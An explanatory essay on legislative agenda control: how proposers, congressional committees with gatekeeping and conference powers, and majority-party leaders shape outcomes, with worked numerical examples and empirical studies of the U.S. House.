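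Ali and colleagues prove that three issues are almost always enough to make a problem manipulable, if members judge policies by their distance from an ideal point. With three issues, the current policy and the setter's ideal are like two points in a room. A very small step from the current policy, at right angles to the direction of her ideal, leaves her almost no worse off. She can take that step in any direction on a plane, and she looks for one that a majority likes.

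To find one, suppose there are nine voters and draw any line across the plane through the current policy. Unless the ideal points line up in an unusual way, no more than two voters have their favourite sideways direction along that line. At least seven voters then favour directions off the line, so at least four favour the same side. A step towards that side pleases those four, and turning it slightly towards the direction favoured by one of the voters on the line makes five. The setter then tilts the step a little towards her own ideal. She gains more from the tilt than she lost from the sideways movement, and the tilt is small enough to keep the majority.

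There is no sideways direction with one issue. With two issues there are only two, and there may be no majority for either. The condition always fails with two issues if the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals.

A setter dealing with only one or two issues may therefore gain by adding another, even one on which she already has what she wants. She can make a concession on it to win votes on the others, then reverse the concession in later rounds. Voting on each subject separately would stop this, though she could still use a bad fallback on each one.

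The theorem is less alarming when voters nearly agree. Ali and colleagues point out that the setter can still reach an ideal far from everyone else's, but she may need a very large number of rounds. Suppose that every voter's ideal lies within 1 unit of a common centre, the fallback is at the centre, and the setter's ideal is 100 units away. With each additional round, a majority must prefer the outcome to what it would get with one round fewer. No majority will prefer an outcome more than 2 units further from the centre, so she would need at least 50 rounds, which few legislatures would allow on one decision.

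A setter who can use side payments gets her way much faster. If any voter has something worth taking, she can propose to take it and divide it among herself and the other voters. Everyone but that voter gains, so the problem is manipulable under any voting rule that gives no individual a veto. Ali and colleagues show that where a proposal needs q votes out of n, she needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to take everything from everyone else, because she can do without n − q votes in each round.

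With nine voters, a setter who can move money around can keep all of it after three rounds if a proposal needs five or six votes to pass, five rounds if it needs seven, and nine if it needs eight. The method fails if the vote must be unanimous. Against a setter who has three rounds, a two-thirds requirement (six votes) therefore protects voters no better than a simple majority. A setter choosing public projects would approve all of them, including those that cost more than they are worth, and make the voters pay.

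### What happens without a last round

These results require a last round, in which the setter makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer and voters can be sure that she won't later change what they accept. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, study a setter who can almost always make another proposal.

In their example, three members divide 10 dollars in whole dollars. The setter is one of them and has a vote, so she needs one other vote. The fallback gives her 3, the second member 3 and the third 4. Members vote no only if a proposal would leave them worse off. In a single vote, the setter can take 7 for herself, leave the second member with 3 and give the third nothing.

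If everyone knows there will be exactly two votes, she can take all 10. She first proposes the same 7–3–0 split. If it passes, the third member has nothing to lose and will let her take the remaining 3 dollars in the second vote. If it fails, the second vote produces the 7–3–0 split anyway. The third member gets nothing either way, so doesn't object.

If the setter can always make another proposal, the second member rejects the 7–3–0 split. If he accepted it, another round of bargaining would leave him with nothing, and rejecting it no longer leads to a final vote that he can't escape. He protects the third member's share because doing so protects his own. Diermeier and Fong find that the result is 4–3–3, so the freedom to reconsider reduces the setter's share from 7 to 4.

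The same thing happens to the chair of the three-member council. Without a last round, she can move from X to W, because nobody can move her from W. But if the fallback is Y, Ben and Cal won't let her move to X, because they know W would follow and they both prefer Y to W. If the fallback is Z, she can get Y but nothing better. Ali and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind a setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single vote, and may do worse.

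Diermeier and Fong's result requires that policies come in steps, such as whole dollars, and that members follow predictable strategies based only on the current fallback. If the setter randomises her proposals, she may still reach her ideal eventually. Diermeier and Fong argue that she can't do so if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss the matter.

In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) consider committees with one or more proposers that stop only when nobody can or will change the fallback. They show that the policies that survive form a "weakly stable set". No winning group that includes a proposer would strictly prefer to move from one policy in the set to another, and for every policy outside the set, some such group likes a policy inside it at least as well. For the three-member council, the set contains W and Y. The council can move from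 Z to Y but not from Y to W.

The European Union's Council of Ministers is closer to this than to a budget referendum. According to Anesi and Seidmann, it reaches over 80 percent of its decisions without a final vote, and the European Commission makes the proposals but can't vote. Having no deadline doesn't guarantee the members a good result. In one of Anesi and Seidmann's examples, a winning group changes the fallback and every member of the group ends up worse off. In another, the whole gain goes to someone who never makes a proposal.

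Ali and colleagues reply that a decision about a particular date must have a last round. Congress can't keep negotiating this year's budget after the year has ended, for example. They extend this reasoning to laws without an expiry date by treating each year's policy as a separate decision, which Congress can change until that year arrives. This seems reasonable for an annual budget but less so for Social Security, where this year's benefits affect what people expect next year. Diermeier and Fong had programs like Social Security in mind, because the rules of such programs stay in force until Congress changes them.

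Ali and colleagues find that, in problems with side payments, voters generally don't need to know the deadline until three rounds before it. A setter without a natural deadline has a reason to create one, for instance by declaring a crisis or attaching her proposal to a bill that raises the debt ceiling.

### Changing setters and lasting ones

The setter in these models keeps her position throughout. If proposers take turns, the advantage may move to whoever goes last. Ali and colleagues cite work by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo on pork-barrel spending, in which the last proposer effectively dictates the outcome. Rotating the right to propose may therefore do little to spread power if everyone knows who will go last.

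A setter who stays for several decisions has a further advantage, because she can reward members later for their votes now. In *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015), a setter proposes one policy in each of two periods. Each policy costs a dollar, which three legislators pay in equal shares. In the second period she needs two votes, so she gives two legislators their money back, gives the other nothing and keeps the remaining third of the dollar.

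She can choose the two she pays from those who supported her in the first period. The only legislator to vote no is then certain to lose a third of a dollar in the second period. If all three vote yes and she picks at random, each has only a one-in-three chance of losing it. Dahm and Glazer show that all three may therefore vote for a first policy that makes every one of them worse off. They cite a real case of punishment in which Senator James Buckley tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill in committee. The other members rejected his amendments and cut the projects in his own state.

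This power depends on how much the setter can withhold. Entitlements reduce it, because she can't take away benefits the law already guarantees. Voting one after another can also help legislators resist, but Dahm and Glazer find that a secret ballot may not be enough.

### A setter who doesn't know what voters want

Ali and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. In practice, a setter often has to learn them from the votes she loses. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a setter who keeps making offers on a single issue until one passes. The voters, but not the setter, have private information about how much change is needed.

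Suppose a superintendent wants to spend as much as possible on repairs but cannot start until voters approve an amount. The decisive voter's ideal is 20 if the damage is small and 50 if it is large. Rather than go without repairs, he will accept up to 40 in the first case and 100 in the second. If the superintendent knew how bad the damage was, she would ask for 40 if it was small and 100 if it was large.

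Starting high and coming down is the best plan against short-sighted voters, but it may fail here because a voter who expects a lower request can reject the first one even when the damage is large. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar argument in 1972 that if buyers expect a monopolist's price to fall, they wait, and the monopolist has to sell at cost. The superintendent would likewise have to settle for 40 in either case.

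Evdokimov shows that the superintendent can often do better, because voters with ideal points on a line can want more than the lowest offer. If the damage is large, the decisive voter's ideal is 50, so he likes 60 as much as 40 and will accept a request close to 60 instead of waiting for 40. This holds if he decides alone, or if his information is much more precise than the other voters'. If his ideal for small damage were 30 instead of 20, the later offer would be 60, which is already the most he would accept, so the superintendent would gain nothing from large damage.

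Facing a committee can make the proposer even stronger. If at least two votes are necessary and all members have equally precise information, she can get close to the full 100 when the damage is large. Two key members may both want to reject 100 to make her think the damage is small. But if only one of them votes no, their votes cancel out as evidence and she proposes 100 again. Since each expects the other to vote yes, neither gains by voting no.

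The right to come back isn't always useful to her. Suppose the decisive voter has the best information. If there is an 80 percent chance that the damage is large, she averages 80 by making a single take-it-or-leave-it request for 100. With the right to revise, she gets either 60 or 40 and averages only 56. If the chance is 25 percent, she averages 45 with the right to revise, compared with the 40 she could safely get in one vote.

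Evdokimov's figures are the most the setter can get, in the limit where voters have nearly perfect information and nobody minds waiting. She gets less in other equilibria. The model has only one issue, so it doesn't show whether a setter facing several issues would keep her near-dictatorial power if she had to guess what the voters wanted.

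## Committees hold power by keeping bills from the floor

A congressional committee has power because it can usually decide whether the House votes on a subject at all. In 1885, Woodrow Wilson called the committees "dim dungeons of silence". A committee seldom has a proposal monopoly, because any member may offer an amendment once its bill reaches the floor under an open rule.

Scholars who think committees hold the main power in Congress begin with who sits on them. *An Examination of Strategic Opportunities Provided by the Conference Committee Procedure* (Nagler 1989) describes a study by Kenneth Shepsle showing that members ask for committees that suit their constituents. Farm-state members care a great deal about farm aid and little about subways, while city members care more about subways. Both groups gain if each controls the subject that matters more to it. A simple exchange of votes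 is fragile, because the city members could accept the farm members' votes for subways this year and cut farm aid the next. If farm members control the agriculture committee, they can keep the bill that would cut farm aid from reaching the floor.

Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu describe this as using committee powers to protect trades against defection. They add that the trades benefit the committees but can leave the legislature as a whole worse off, so it isn't clear why a majority would agree to the arrangement.

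### Which fallbacks a committee protects

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay modelled the committee's decision in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983). Before it reports a bill, the committee works out what the floor would do to it. The committee doesn't report the bill if it prefers the policy that would apply without one to that result.

Suppose Congress is deciding how many billions of dollars to spend on farm aid. The floor's median member wants 50 and the committee wants 80. Under an open rule, the figure in the committee's bill makes no difference, because someone will offer 50 as an amendment and 50 beats every other figure. The committee is therefore choosing between 50, if it sends a bill to the floor, and the fallback, if it doesn't. It prefers any fallback between 50 and 110, because all of those are closer to 80 than 50 is.

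These fallbacks form the committee's *blocked range*. If the floor median is at F and the committee is at a higher point C, the range runs from F to 2C − F. Its width is twice the distance between F and C, so a committee that agrees with the floor has nothing to block.

| Fallback | Outcome under an open rule | Outcome under a closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 (no bill) | 60 (no bill) |
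| 90 | 90 (no bill) | 80 |
| 120 | 50 | 80 |

With a fallback of 90, the committee and the floor median both want to spend less. Under a closed rule, the committee would propose 80, and the floor median would accept because 80 is closer to 50 than 90 is. Under an open rule, the committee expects the floor to amend a bill for 80 down to 50, so it reports nothing and spending stays at 90. Both are worse off than they would be under a closed rule. The floor would do better if it could promise to stop at 80, but an open rule doesn't make that promise binding.

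With a fallback of 30, both the committee and the floor want to spend more, so the committee sends a bill to the floor whether or not the floor may amend it. If the floor may amend the bill, it raises spending to 50. If it may not, the committee proposes 70, which the floor finds no worse than 30 because both are 20 away from 50.

A pure gatekeeper can therefore preserve a policy but can't create one. Every outcome in the open-rule column is either the fallback or the floor median's ideal, so the committee gets 80 only if 80 is already law. A gatekeeper needs a good fallback, whereas a monopoly proposer like the school board gains from a bad one. If a program that pays 80 expires and the fallback drops to 0, a committee that can only block bills ends up with 50, while one with a closed rule could get 80 again.

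Gatekeeping also makes policy respond unevenly to elections. Suppose the law sets spending at 50 and an election moves the floor median to 20. The blocked range now runs from 20 to 140, so the committee blocks any cut and spending stays at 50. If the election had moved the floor median to 70, the committee would have released a bill and spending would have risen to 70.

### How the committee expects members to vote

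The committee also has to predict whether members will vote *sincerely*, choosing the option they prefer in each vote, or *strategically*, considering what each result would lead to. When the options lie on a single line, this makes no difference. The median member's preferences decide every vote, so the result is 50 either way.

Whether members vote sincerely or strategically can matter when a bill covers several issues. Suppose the House votes first on an amendment to the committee's bill and then chooses between the resulting text and the fallback. One majority prefers the bill to the fallback, a different majority prefers the amended text to the bill, and a third prefers the fallback to the amended text. If members vote sincerely, the amendment passes, the amended bill fails and the fallback stands. If they vote strategically, those who prefer the bill to the fallback see that the amendment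 would lead to the bill's defeat. They all vote against the amendment, even those who like it, and the bill passes.

A committee that expects sincere votes therefore has no reason to report this bill, while one that expects strategic votes does. But strategic voting doesn't protect the committee from an amended text that a majority prefers to both the bill and the fallback, because that text passes whether members vote sincerely or strategically.

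In a 1985 working version of their paper on committee power, Shepsle and Weingast argued that a committee does better if it anticipates amendments when choosing its opening bill than if it proposes what it most wants and leaves the rest to the floor. They cited House appropriations bills from 1973 to 1982, where amendments passed 81 percent of the time when the subcommittee's chair supported them and 26 percent of the time when the chair opposed them. They concluded that the floor is not necessarily defeating a committee when it passes many amendments to the committee's bill. That is fair, but the floor still overruled chairs on about a quarter of the amendments they opposed. Chairs may also have backed amendments they expected to pass, which would produce the same gap in passage rates even if they had no influence.

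### A second chance to kill the bill

The simple model assumes that a committee can keep a bill from reaching the floor. But in the House, a majority can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, and the Speaker can create a special committee to handle a subject. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, asked why majorities so rarely use these methods against a committee that blocks what they want.

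The traditional explanation of committee power was deference, in which members leave other committees alone so that others will leave theirs alone. Shepsle and Weingast thought this described the behaviour without explaining it. Members often have good reason to break the arrangement, and its terms are too vague for anyone to know when they have broken it. Punishment can help enforce it. When Senator Buckley tried to trim a public works bill, the only result was that his own state lost a project. But a committee can punish members this way only if it regularly handles bills with benefits it can withhold from one member at a time, and many committees do not. A committee can also avoid trouble by writing bills the floor will like, but then it yields to the floor.

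They argued that committees are strong because they can reject a bill after the floor passes it. In the farm bill example, the fallback is 90. If a majority forces the bill out and passes 50, a committee with a later veto rejects it and 90 stands. Forcing the bill out achieves nothing unless the floor passes a figure the committee prefers to 90, which means one above 70.

When policy options can be placed on a single line, a later veto mostly protects the committee from losses. With several issues, it can also help the committee get what it wants, as in this simplified version of Shepsle and Weingast's example. Three members decide by majority vote, and one of them is the committee.

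| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Amended bill | Fallback | Committee's bill |
| Member 2 | Amended bill | Committee's bill | Fallback |
| Committee | Committee's bill | Fallback | Amended bill |

(These preferences don't fit on a line. Each option is somebody's worst, and on a line nobody ranks the middle option last.)

Without a later veto, Members 1 and 2 would pass the amendment and then the amended bill. The committee foresees this and keeps the bill from the floor, so the fallback stands even though Member 2 and the committee both prefer the original bill. With a later veto, the committee would veto the amended bill, so passing the amendment would lead to the fallback. Member 2 likes the fallback least and therefore votes with the committee against the amendment. The original bill, which is the committee's favourite outcome, then passes without the committee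 using its veto.

To an observer, Member 2 would seem to be deferring to the committee, and she might describe it that way herself. Shepsle and Weingast's account differs from the traditional one in predicting when she will stop deferring. If the committee dislikes an amendment but still prefers the amended bill to the fallback, its threat to block the bill isn't credible, so she has no reason not to offer the amendment.

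The same example shows why Member 1 might propose an amendment that is sure to make the committee veto the bill. He prefers the fallback to the committee's bill, so he gains if the amendment passes and the committee vetoes the result. This works only if Member 2 can't safely vote strategically, perhaps because her constituents would see only that she had opposed something popular.

### The conference between the House and Senate

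According to Shepsle and Weingast, this second chance comes in the *conference committee*, a temporary panel that settles the differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. Its members, called conferees, come mostly from the standing committees that handled the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2019) explains that a majority of each chamber's conferees must approve the agreement. Each chamber may give its conferees nonbinding instructions beforehand. The agreed text then goes back to both chambers, which may not amend it.

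A new law that goes through a conference must therefore be better for four groups than the fallback: a House majority, a Senate majority, and a majority of each chamber's conferees. If the conferees from either committee prefer the fallback to everything the other three groups would accept, they can refuse to agree.

The conferees also become setters at the end of the process. If the fallback is 30, the House amends the farm bill to 50, and the Senate passes 65, the conferees may bring back 65. The House median member would rather have 50, but she prefers 65 to 30 and can no longer propose an alternative. The conferees couldn't bring back 70, the most she would accept, because under the rules they are supposed to stay between the two chambers' positions.

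Not all conferees fight for their own chamber's version. Nagler quotes Senator Specter's complaint that, in a conference on a 1983 spending bill, the House committee's chair offered to accept the Senate position, but the Senate committee's chair insisted on accepting the House position. Shepsle and Weingast suggest that a conference may often be a meeting of like-minded people. On farm prices, for example, members of the two agriculture subcommittees may have more in common with one another than with the rest of their own chambers.

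An agreement between such committees can outlast the majorities that passed it. Even if most members of both chambers later want to change the law, any new bill has to get past the same two committees. Shepsle and Weingast concluded that an election can change either chamber a great deal without changing policy, while new members on a single committee may be enough to change it. Their example was the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices, which changed course in the 1970s after the membership changed on its Senate oversight committee but not on the House one.

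### Did the conferees have a veto?

The argument depends on committee members controlling the conference delegations, so Shepsle and Weingast checked who served as conferees from 1981 to 1983. On appropriations bills, they found only one conferee who didn't sit on an appropriations committee. On other legislation, outsiders made up about 1 percent of conferees in the Senate and less in the House. In 18 of 26 appropriations conferences, both delegations consisted of exactly the members of the subcommittees that had written the bill.

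This shows that committees had the opportunity to use a later veto, but not that they used it, that the floor changed its votes in anticipation, or that the final laws were closer to what the committees wanted. Shepsle and Weingast said they weren't offering a full empirical analysis.

Later that year, in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast 1987), Krehbiel objected that committees had never had a later veto that others couldn't get around, and that their chambers kept them under close control. Shepsle and Weingast defended their model in the same paper.

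House and Senate procedure partly supports Krehbiel's objection, because the chambers can settle their differences without a conference. One can accept the other's amendments, or they can send the bill back and forth with further amendments until they agree. They can also return to this method if a conference fails. Nagler also points to a 1974 House rule under which most conferees must be members who, in the Speaker's judgment, generally supported the House position. A Speaker who follows the rule can keep a hostile committee from dominating the delegation.

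Shepsle and Weingast had already conceded in their notes that a bill isn't necessarily dead if the conferees reject it, since the chambers may exchange amendments or name new conferees, though they added that a failed conference often does irreparable harm in practice. They also said that they had no explicit enforcement mechanism to explain why the Speaker appoints committee members as conferees. Their account therefore depends on a custom, though they had set out to explain committee power without one.

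Krehbiel's objection rules out an absolute veto, but a committee can still gain from a veto that is difficult to get around. Suppose the fallback for farm aid is 90 and, leaving the Senate aside, the floor median can bypass the conferees and pass her ideal of 50. If the delay and effort are as bad for her as moving policy 15 away from her ideal, the conferees can bring back 65 and she will accept it. If bypassing them takes no delay or effort, they can get only 50. If the delay and effort are as bad for her as moving policy 30 or more, they can get 80. The conferees' power therefore depends on how difficult they are to bypass, which can't be learned from a list of their names.

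Nagler tested whether the conference procedure makes chambers defer to committees. He used votes on appropriations bills from 1973 to 1980 to estimate legislators' ideal points, the policies they most preferred. Earlier researchers had counted how often the committee's position won on the floor, but he points out that a high success rate can simply mean that the committee and the floor agree, or that the committee proposes only what it expects to pass. He concluded that the conference procedure didn't produce deference to committees, and he found no sign of deference at all.

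He also describes a study by Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, who compared the ideal points of a Senate committee and the full Senate on the minimum wage and found no evidence of committee influence. The study covered a single bill, in the chamber with the looser rules.

Nagler's result is stronger evidence because it covers many bills, but he warns that other committees may behave differently. He chose appropriations bills because they come up every year and their amounts are easy to compare. They are a poor test of veto power, though. Agencies lose their funding if a bill dies and nothing replaces it, so a committee that supports those agencies can't credibly threaten to kill the bill. Appropriations are a better test of whether conferees gain from writing the final text, because a bad outcome if the bill fails should help them. Nagler found no sign of that gain either.

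### Committees without conferences

Shepsle and Weingast reported that even in the 1980s, up to three-quarters of public laws avoided a conference, although nearly all major bills went to one. Conferences have since almost disappeared. According to Roll Call's *conference calls a rare occurrence* (2022), conferees filed 66 reports in the Congress of 1995–96 and three in that of 2019–20. The Congress of 2021–22 produced none, and that of 2023–24 produced one. The Congressional Research Service's *Whither the Role of Conference Committees* noted in 2008 that the exchange of amendments, known as "ping pong", was partly replacing the conference on significant bills.

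By Shepsle and Weingast's own reasoning, this should weaken the committees. They predicted that a two-chamber legislature would have strong committees only if those committees played the central part in settling differences between the chambers. They gave Britain as an example of a legislature without strong committees, because the cabinet controls the agenda in both houses and has little need for a conference.

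Some committees still influence bills late in the process by less formal means. In November 2025, Federal News Network reported in *Lawmakers to finalize NDAA by week's end* that negotiators were about to finish the annual defence policy bill. Representative Rob Wittman said that the two armed services committees had resolved their disputes and that the remaining work was with other committees whose subjects the bill touched. Those committees could waive their claims or revise their language until the armed services leaders agreed to include it.

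As in a conference, a few committee leaders decide what goes into the final text. Unlike a conference report, however, that text is not automatically protected from amendment. When a bill comes back from the Senate with changes, the House often considers it under a special rule from the Rules Committee. The majority party's leaders then largely determine whether members can reopen what the committees have settled.

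## The majority party holds the gate

The majority party in the House chooses the Speaker and chairs every committee. Scholars long doubted that this gave the party much power, because American parties can't count on their members to vote together and the standard account described the postwar Congress as "committee government". Cox and McCubbins challenged that account in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993). In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), they argued that the majority party has controlled what the House votes on since 1890, when the House adopted the rules named after Speaker Thomas Reed.

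They call the majority party a *procedural cartel*. A cartel is a group of sellers who control the supply of a good, and in the House that good is access to the floor. A member who wants a hearing, a special rule or a date for a vote has to get it from an officeholder, and nearly all of those officeholders belong to the majority party.

Cox and McCubbins compare the party to a law firm. Its senior partners are the Speaker, the committee chairs and others with power over the agenda. Their minimal duty to the firm is never to use their offices to push a bill that would pass on the floor against the wishes of most of their party.

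### Why members hand over the agenda

Voters judge candidates partly by their party, so a member's chance of re-election depends in part on the party's reputation, which Cox and McCubbins call its brand name. That reputation depends in part on the party's record in Congress, which includes the old laws it has protected as well as the new ones it has passed.

Individual members have little reason to protect this shared reputation. If a member drops a bill that would help her in her district but split her party in public, she alone loses out, while her colleagues get most of the benefit. The senior partners have a stronger reason to care, because they lose their chairs and the speakership if the party loses its majority. Members therefore give them power over the agenda and expect them to keep such bills off the floor.

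Floor time is also scarce. Every important bill needs some, and members would soon use it up if they all had an equal claim to it. A majority that reserves floor time for its own members gains at the minority's expense. Cox and McCubbins think this is why governing coalitions control the agenda in most busy legislatures, including parliaments, where cabinet ministers hold powers like those of the House's chairs.

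Krehbiel, who also disputed the committees' veto, had a strong objection to earlier theories of party power. He argued that if the two parties' efforts to win votes cancel out, each bill ends up at the floor median, whichever party has the majority. Cox and McCubbins reply that the majority can still choose which subjects come up. If Democratic leaders could stop every bill that would move policy to the right, every change in policy would be to the left, even if each bill ended at the floor median and no member voted against his or her own opinion.

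They add that this example overstates their claim, because even Democrats would want to move some policies to the right if existing law were far enough to the left.

### The party's blocked range

We can find the exact limit the same way we found the committee's blocked range, with the party's median member in place of the committee. Suppose the floor median is at 0, the majority party's median is at 30, and leaders act as the party's median member would. Bills come up under an open rule, so any bill that reaches the floor ends at 0. The leaders allow a vote only if the party median prefers 0 to the fallback.

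The party median is 30 away from 0, so she prefers any fallback between 0 and 60 to an outcome of 0. Carson, Monroe and Robinson, in *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, derive the same range for a Democratic majority, with left and right reversed.

| Fallback | Party median's distance from the fallback | Her distance from 0 | Leaders' decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 50 | 30 | Allow a vote | 0 |
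| 20 | 10 | 30 | Block | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | Block | 50 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | Allow a vote | 0 |

With a fallback of 20, a majority of the House would vote to move policy to 0, but the majority party's leaders block the bill. With a fallback of 70, the fallback is too far to the right even for most of the majority party, so the leaders let the bill through and policy moves to 0, although the party median would have preferred 30.

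A party is *rolled* when a bill passes although most of the party's members voted against it. In this model, that can't happen to the majority party. If the fallback is 70, everyone whose ideal point is below 35 votes for the bill, including the party median and all the members to her left. If the fallback is −20, everyone above −10 votes for it, including the party median and all the members to her right. Either way, at least half the party votes for the bill.

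The minority party has no such protection. If its median is at −30, it would rather keep a fallback of −20 than see policy move to 0, but the majority's leaders bring up the bill and it passes. In the model, the minority is therefore rolled regularly and the majority never. In practice, leaders misjudge votes and sometimes let through a bill that most of their party opposes, so the prediction is that the majority is almost never rolled. Carson and colleagues note that Cox and McCubbins found this pattern on final-passage votes.

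### Who pays for the gate

The blocked range benefits the party median but leaves some of her colleagues worse off. For example, if current policy is at 50, a majority member whose ideal point is 10 is 40 away from it. She would be only 10 away if the House could vote, but her own party's leaders prevent the vote.

She does gain from some blocks, since she prefers a fallback of 15 to 0. To see whether she gains or loses overall, suppose the fallbacks on different issues are spread evenly between 0 and 60. The table shows how far, on average, policy ends up from each member's ideal.

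| Member's ideal point | Average distance without the gate | Average distance with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 21.7 |
| 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 45 | 45 | 18.8 |

(For a member at x, the average with the gate is (x² + (60 − x)²) / 120, which equals x when x is about 17.6.)

Majority members between 0 and 17.6 lose on policy, and those further from the floor median gain. The break-even point is 29 percent of the way across the blocked range. Jenkins and Monroe (2012), in *Buying Negative Agenda Control in the U.S. House*, likewise find that gatekeeping hurts members in the 30 percent of the range nearest the floor median.

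Moderates' policy losses don't appear in the voting record. A member at 10 is never on the losing side when a bill passes, because she prefers 0 to every fallback the leaders let the House change. Carson and colleagues call members between the two medians "protected" for this reason. A member at 45 gains much more from the gate but is sometimes rolled, meaning that he votes no and the bill passes anyway. This happens if the fallback is 70, which he prefers to 0. Counting rolls would therefore suggest that moderates benefit most from the gate, even though they are the ones who get worse policy because of it.

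They are also the members whose votes the party most needs. If it holds 230 of the 435 seats, 13 defectors could join the minority and make a majority of 218. The leaders' power to block bills that a floor majority wants therefore depends on the cooperation of the members who lose most from it.

### Keeping the moderates

Cox and McCubbins give several reasons for moderates to stay. Moderates share the party's reputation, and a member who breaks with the party on its control of the House risks losing promotion, help with her own bills and eventually her place in the party. A group large enough to bring down the majority could avoid this punishment, but its members would lose the privileged access to the floor that comes with being in the majority.

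Leaders can also pay members for their policy losses. Jenkins and Monroe studied the campaign money that party leaders give to members and found that it favoured the moderates who lose on policy. The theory requires this pattern, but leaders who only wanted to keep their majority would also send money to moderates, who often represent closely divided districts. Money beyond what the closeness of the race would explain is stronger evidence of payment for policy losses.

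Party leaders also reward members with offices. *Paved with Partisan Intentions* (Kinnard and Patty 2023) cites Cox and McCubbins's argument that loyal members are more likely to get seats on the committees that matter most to the party (Appropriations, Rules, and Ways and Means). Kinnard and Patty add that an office is worth more to its holder if it comes with freedom to set policy, but that the holder can use this freedom against the party. In their model, a Speaker weighs how closely a member shares her aims against how able the member is, for instance at raising money or holding a coalition together. Any member will accept an office with enough freedom, but the Speaker will grant only a limited amount. This may help explain why leaders who appoint mavericks often give them wide discretion.

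*Vote buying and negative agenda control* (Van Parys 2026) points out that when interest groups pay to keep a bill off the floor, the payments are hard to study because they leave no vote to examine. In the paper's model, a group that likes the fallback pays a legislator to oppose a bill. The agenda setter learns how the legislator intends to vote, expects to lose and doesn't bring the bill up.

He applied this to the Build Back Better Act, a large spending bill that never reached the Senate floor in 2021 because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, were undecided or opposed. He estimated the campaign contributions each would have received if the Senate hadn't been considering the bill. Sinema received significantly more than the estimate, but Manchin did not. The donors were outside groups, so this isn't evidence about party leaders. But it does show why we can learn little from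 a lack of visible vote buying about whether side payments hold a cartel together.

### Why blocking takes less discipline

Suppose the fallback is 20 and the party wants to move policy to 30. More than half the House has an ideal point below 25 and therefore prefers 20. To win, the leaders would have to persuade moderates to vote on the record for a change that they, and probably their constituents, oppose. The leaders can keep policy at 20 just by leaving the bill in committee, and a moderate who wanted policy at 0 can still tell her constituents that she would have voted for the bill.

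Lindstädt and Vander Wielen argue in *Dynamic Partisanship* that voting with the party hurts members at elections, so parties pursue partisan bills when the next election is still far off. Blocking a bill avoids much of this harm because it doesn't require a vote on the bill itself.

Controlling the agenda still requires some party discipline. The majority has to elect its own candidate as Speaker and adopt its own rules. Its members also have to support special rules that keep unwanted amendments off the floor, even when they would like to vote for those amendments. Cox and McCubbins accept that their theory depends on the majority winning key procedural votes, and that leaders may have to influence members to win them. Leaders can ask for these votes more easily because voters pay less attention to procedure than to substance.

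They also assume that appealing to the floor is slow and difficult enough that most blocked bills stay blocked. They compare the argument that any majority can force a bill out of committee to the Coase theorem, an economic result about what people would agree to if bargaining cost nothing. They consider the argument a useful benchmark but a poor description of the House.

A majority party can also use its offices to bring up bills it wants, but this depends much more on agreement among its members. If members disagree, they won't want their colleagues to propose changes freely, so they give more people the power to block bills. Each new bill then requires more negotiation, and the main benefit of being in the majority is keeping divisive subjects off the floor. If members largely agree, they can weaken these vetoes and let their leaders propose more.

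John Aldrich and David Rohde argued that party leaders become stronger as their members become more alike. Cox and McCubbins accept a version of this for positive agenda control, the power to get wanted bills to a vote, but not for the power to block bills. Even in the 1950s, when Democrats were badly divided between North and South, they kept control of the agenda-setting offices and still passed some new laws they agreed on.

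### The majority of the majority

Cox and McCubbins quote Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker from 1999 to 2007, as saying publicly that a Speaker's job isn't to advance bills against the wishes of "the majority of his majority". The practice of holding back such bills became known as the Hastert rule, although it isn't in the House rules.

Before scheduling a bill, the leaders ask their members how they would vote. Suppose the majority party has 220 members, of whom 90 support a bill and 130 oppose it, while all 215 members of the minority support it. The bill would pass with 305 votes, but under the practice of scheduling only bills that most of the majority party supports, the Speaker doesn't schedule it. The bill is stopped without anyone having to vote against it, and there is no recorded vote showing that a large majority of the House wanted it.

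The practice is informal, so a Speaker can break it at any time. Republican leaders did so in January 2013, when the House passed a partial extension of the Bush-era tax cuts and a Hurricane Sandy relief bill, both over the opposition of most Republicans. They did so again the next month with the Violence Against Women Act and in March 2015 with funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

The fallback helps explain at least two of these cases. Without a tax bill, rates would have gone up for most taxpayers, and without a funding bill, a large department would have run out of money. In Richman's *The electoral costs of party agenda setting* (2015), a majority party is most likely to allow change on the issues where blocking it would be riskiest, so it should sometimes be rolled. Members who know that the other party's votes will pass a necessary bill can also vote no without having to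 live with the fallback, so some who opposed these bills may have been relieved to see them pass.

A Speaker who ignores his party's wishes risks his job. In October 2023, a small group of Republicans joined the Democrats to remove Kevin McCarthy, who had just relied on Democratic votes to keep the government open. The group was far less than half of the House Republicans, but the party's majority was so small that their votes were enough.

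Green (2024) argues that House Republicans had been losing their ability to act as a cartel for some time because of changes inside and outside Congress. In the Congress of 2023–24, they repeatedly struggled to choose a Speaker, manage the agenda and pass major bills. The hard-liners on the Rules Committee weakened the party's positive agenda control, but this didn't by itself give Democrats access to the floor. Once Speaker Mike Johnson began to bypass the hard-liners by suspending the rules, he needed Democratic support for each bill, and a majority of Republicans could no longer be sure of blocking bills they disliked. What reached the floor then depended more on Johnson's judgment of what had to pass than on what his party's median member wanted.

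### Do voters reward control of the agenda?

Cox and McCubbins argue that members accept the majority party's control of the agenda because a good record improves the party's reputation, which wins votes. If so, majority candidates should do better after their party has controlled the agenda well. Fortunato and Monroe tested this prediction directly in *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the US House* (2018).

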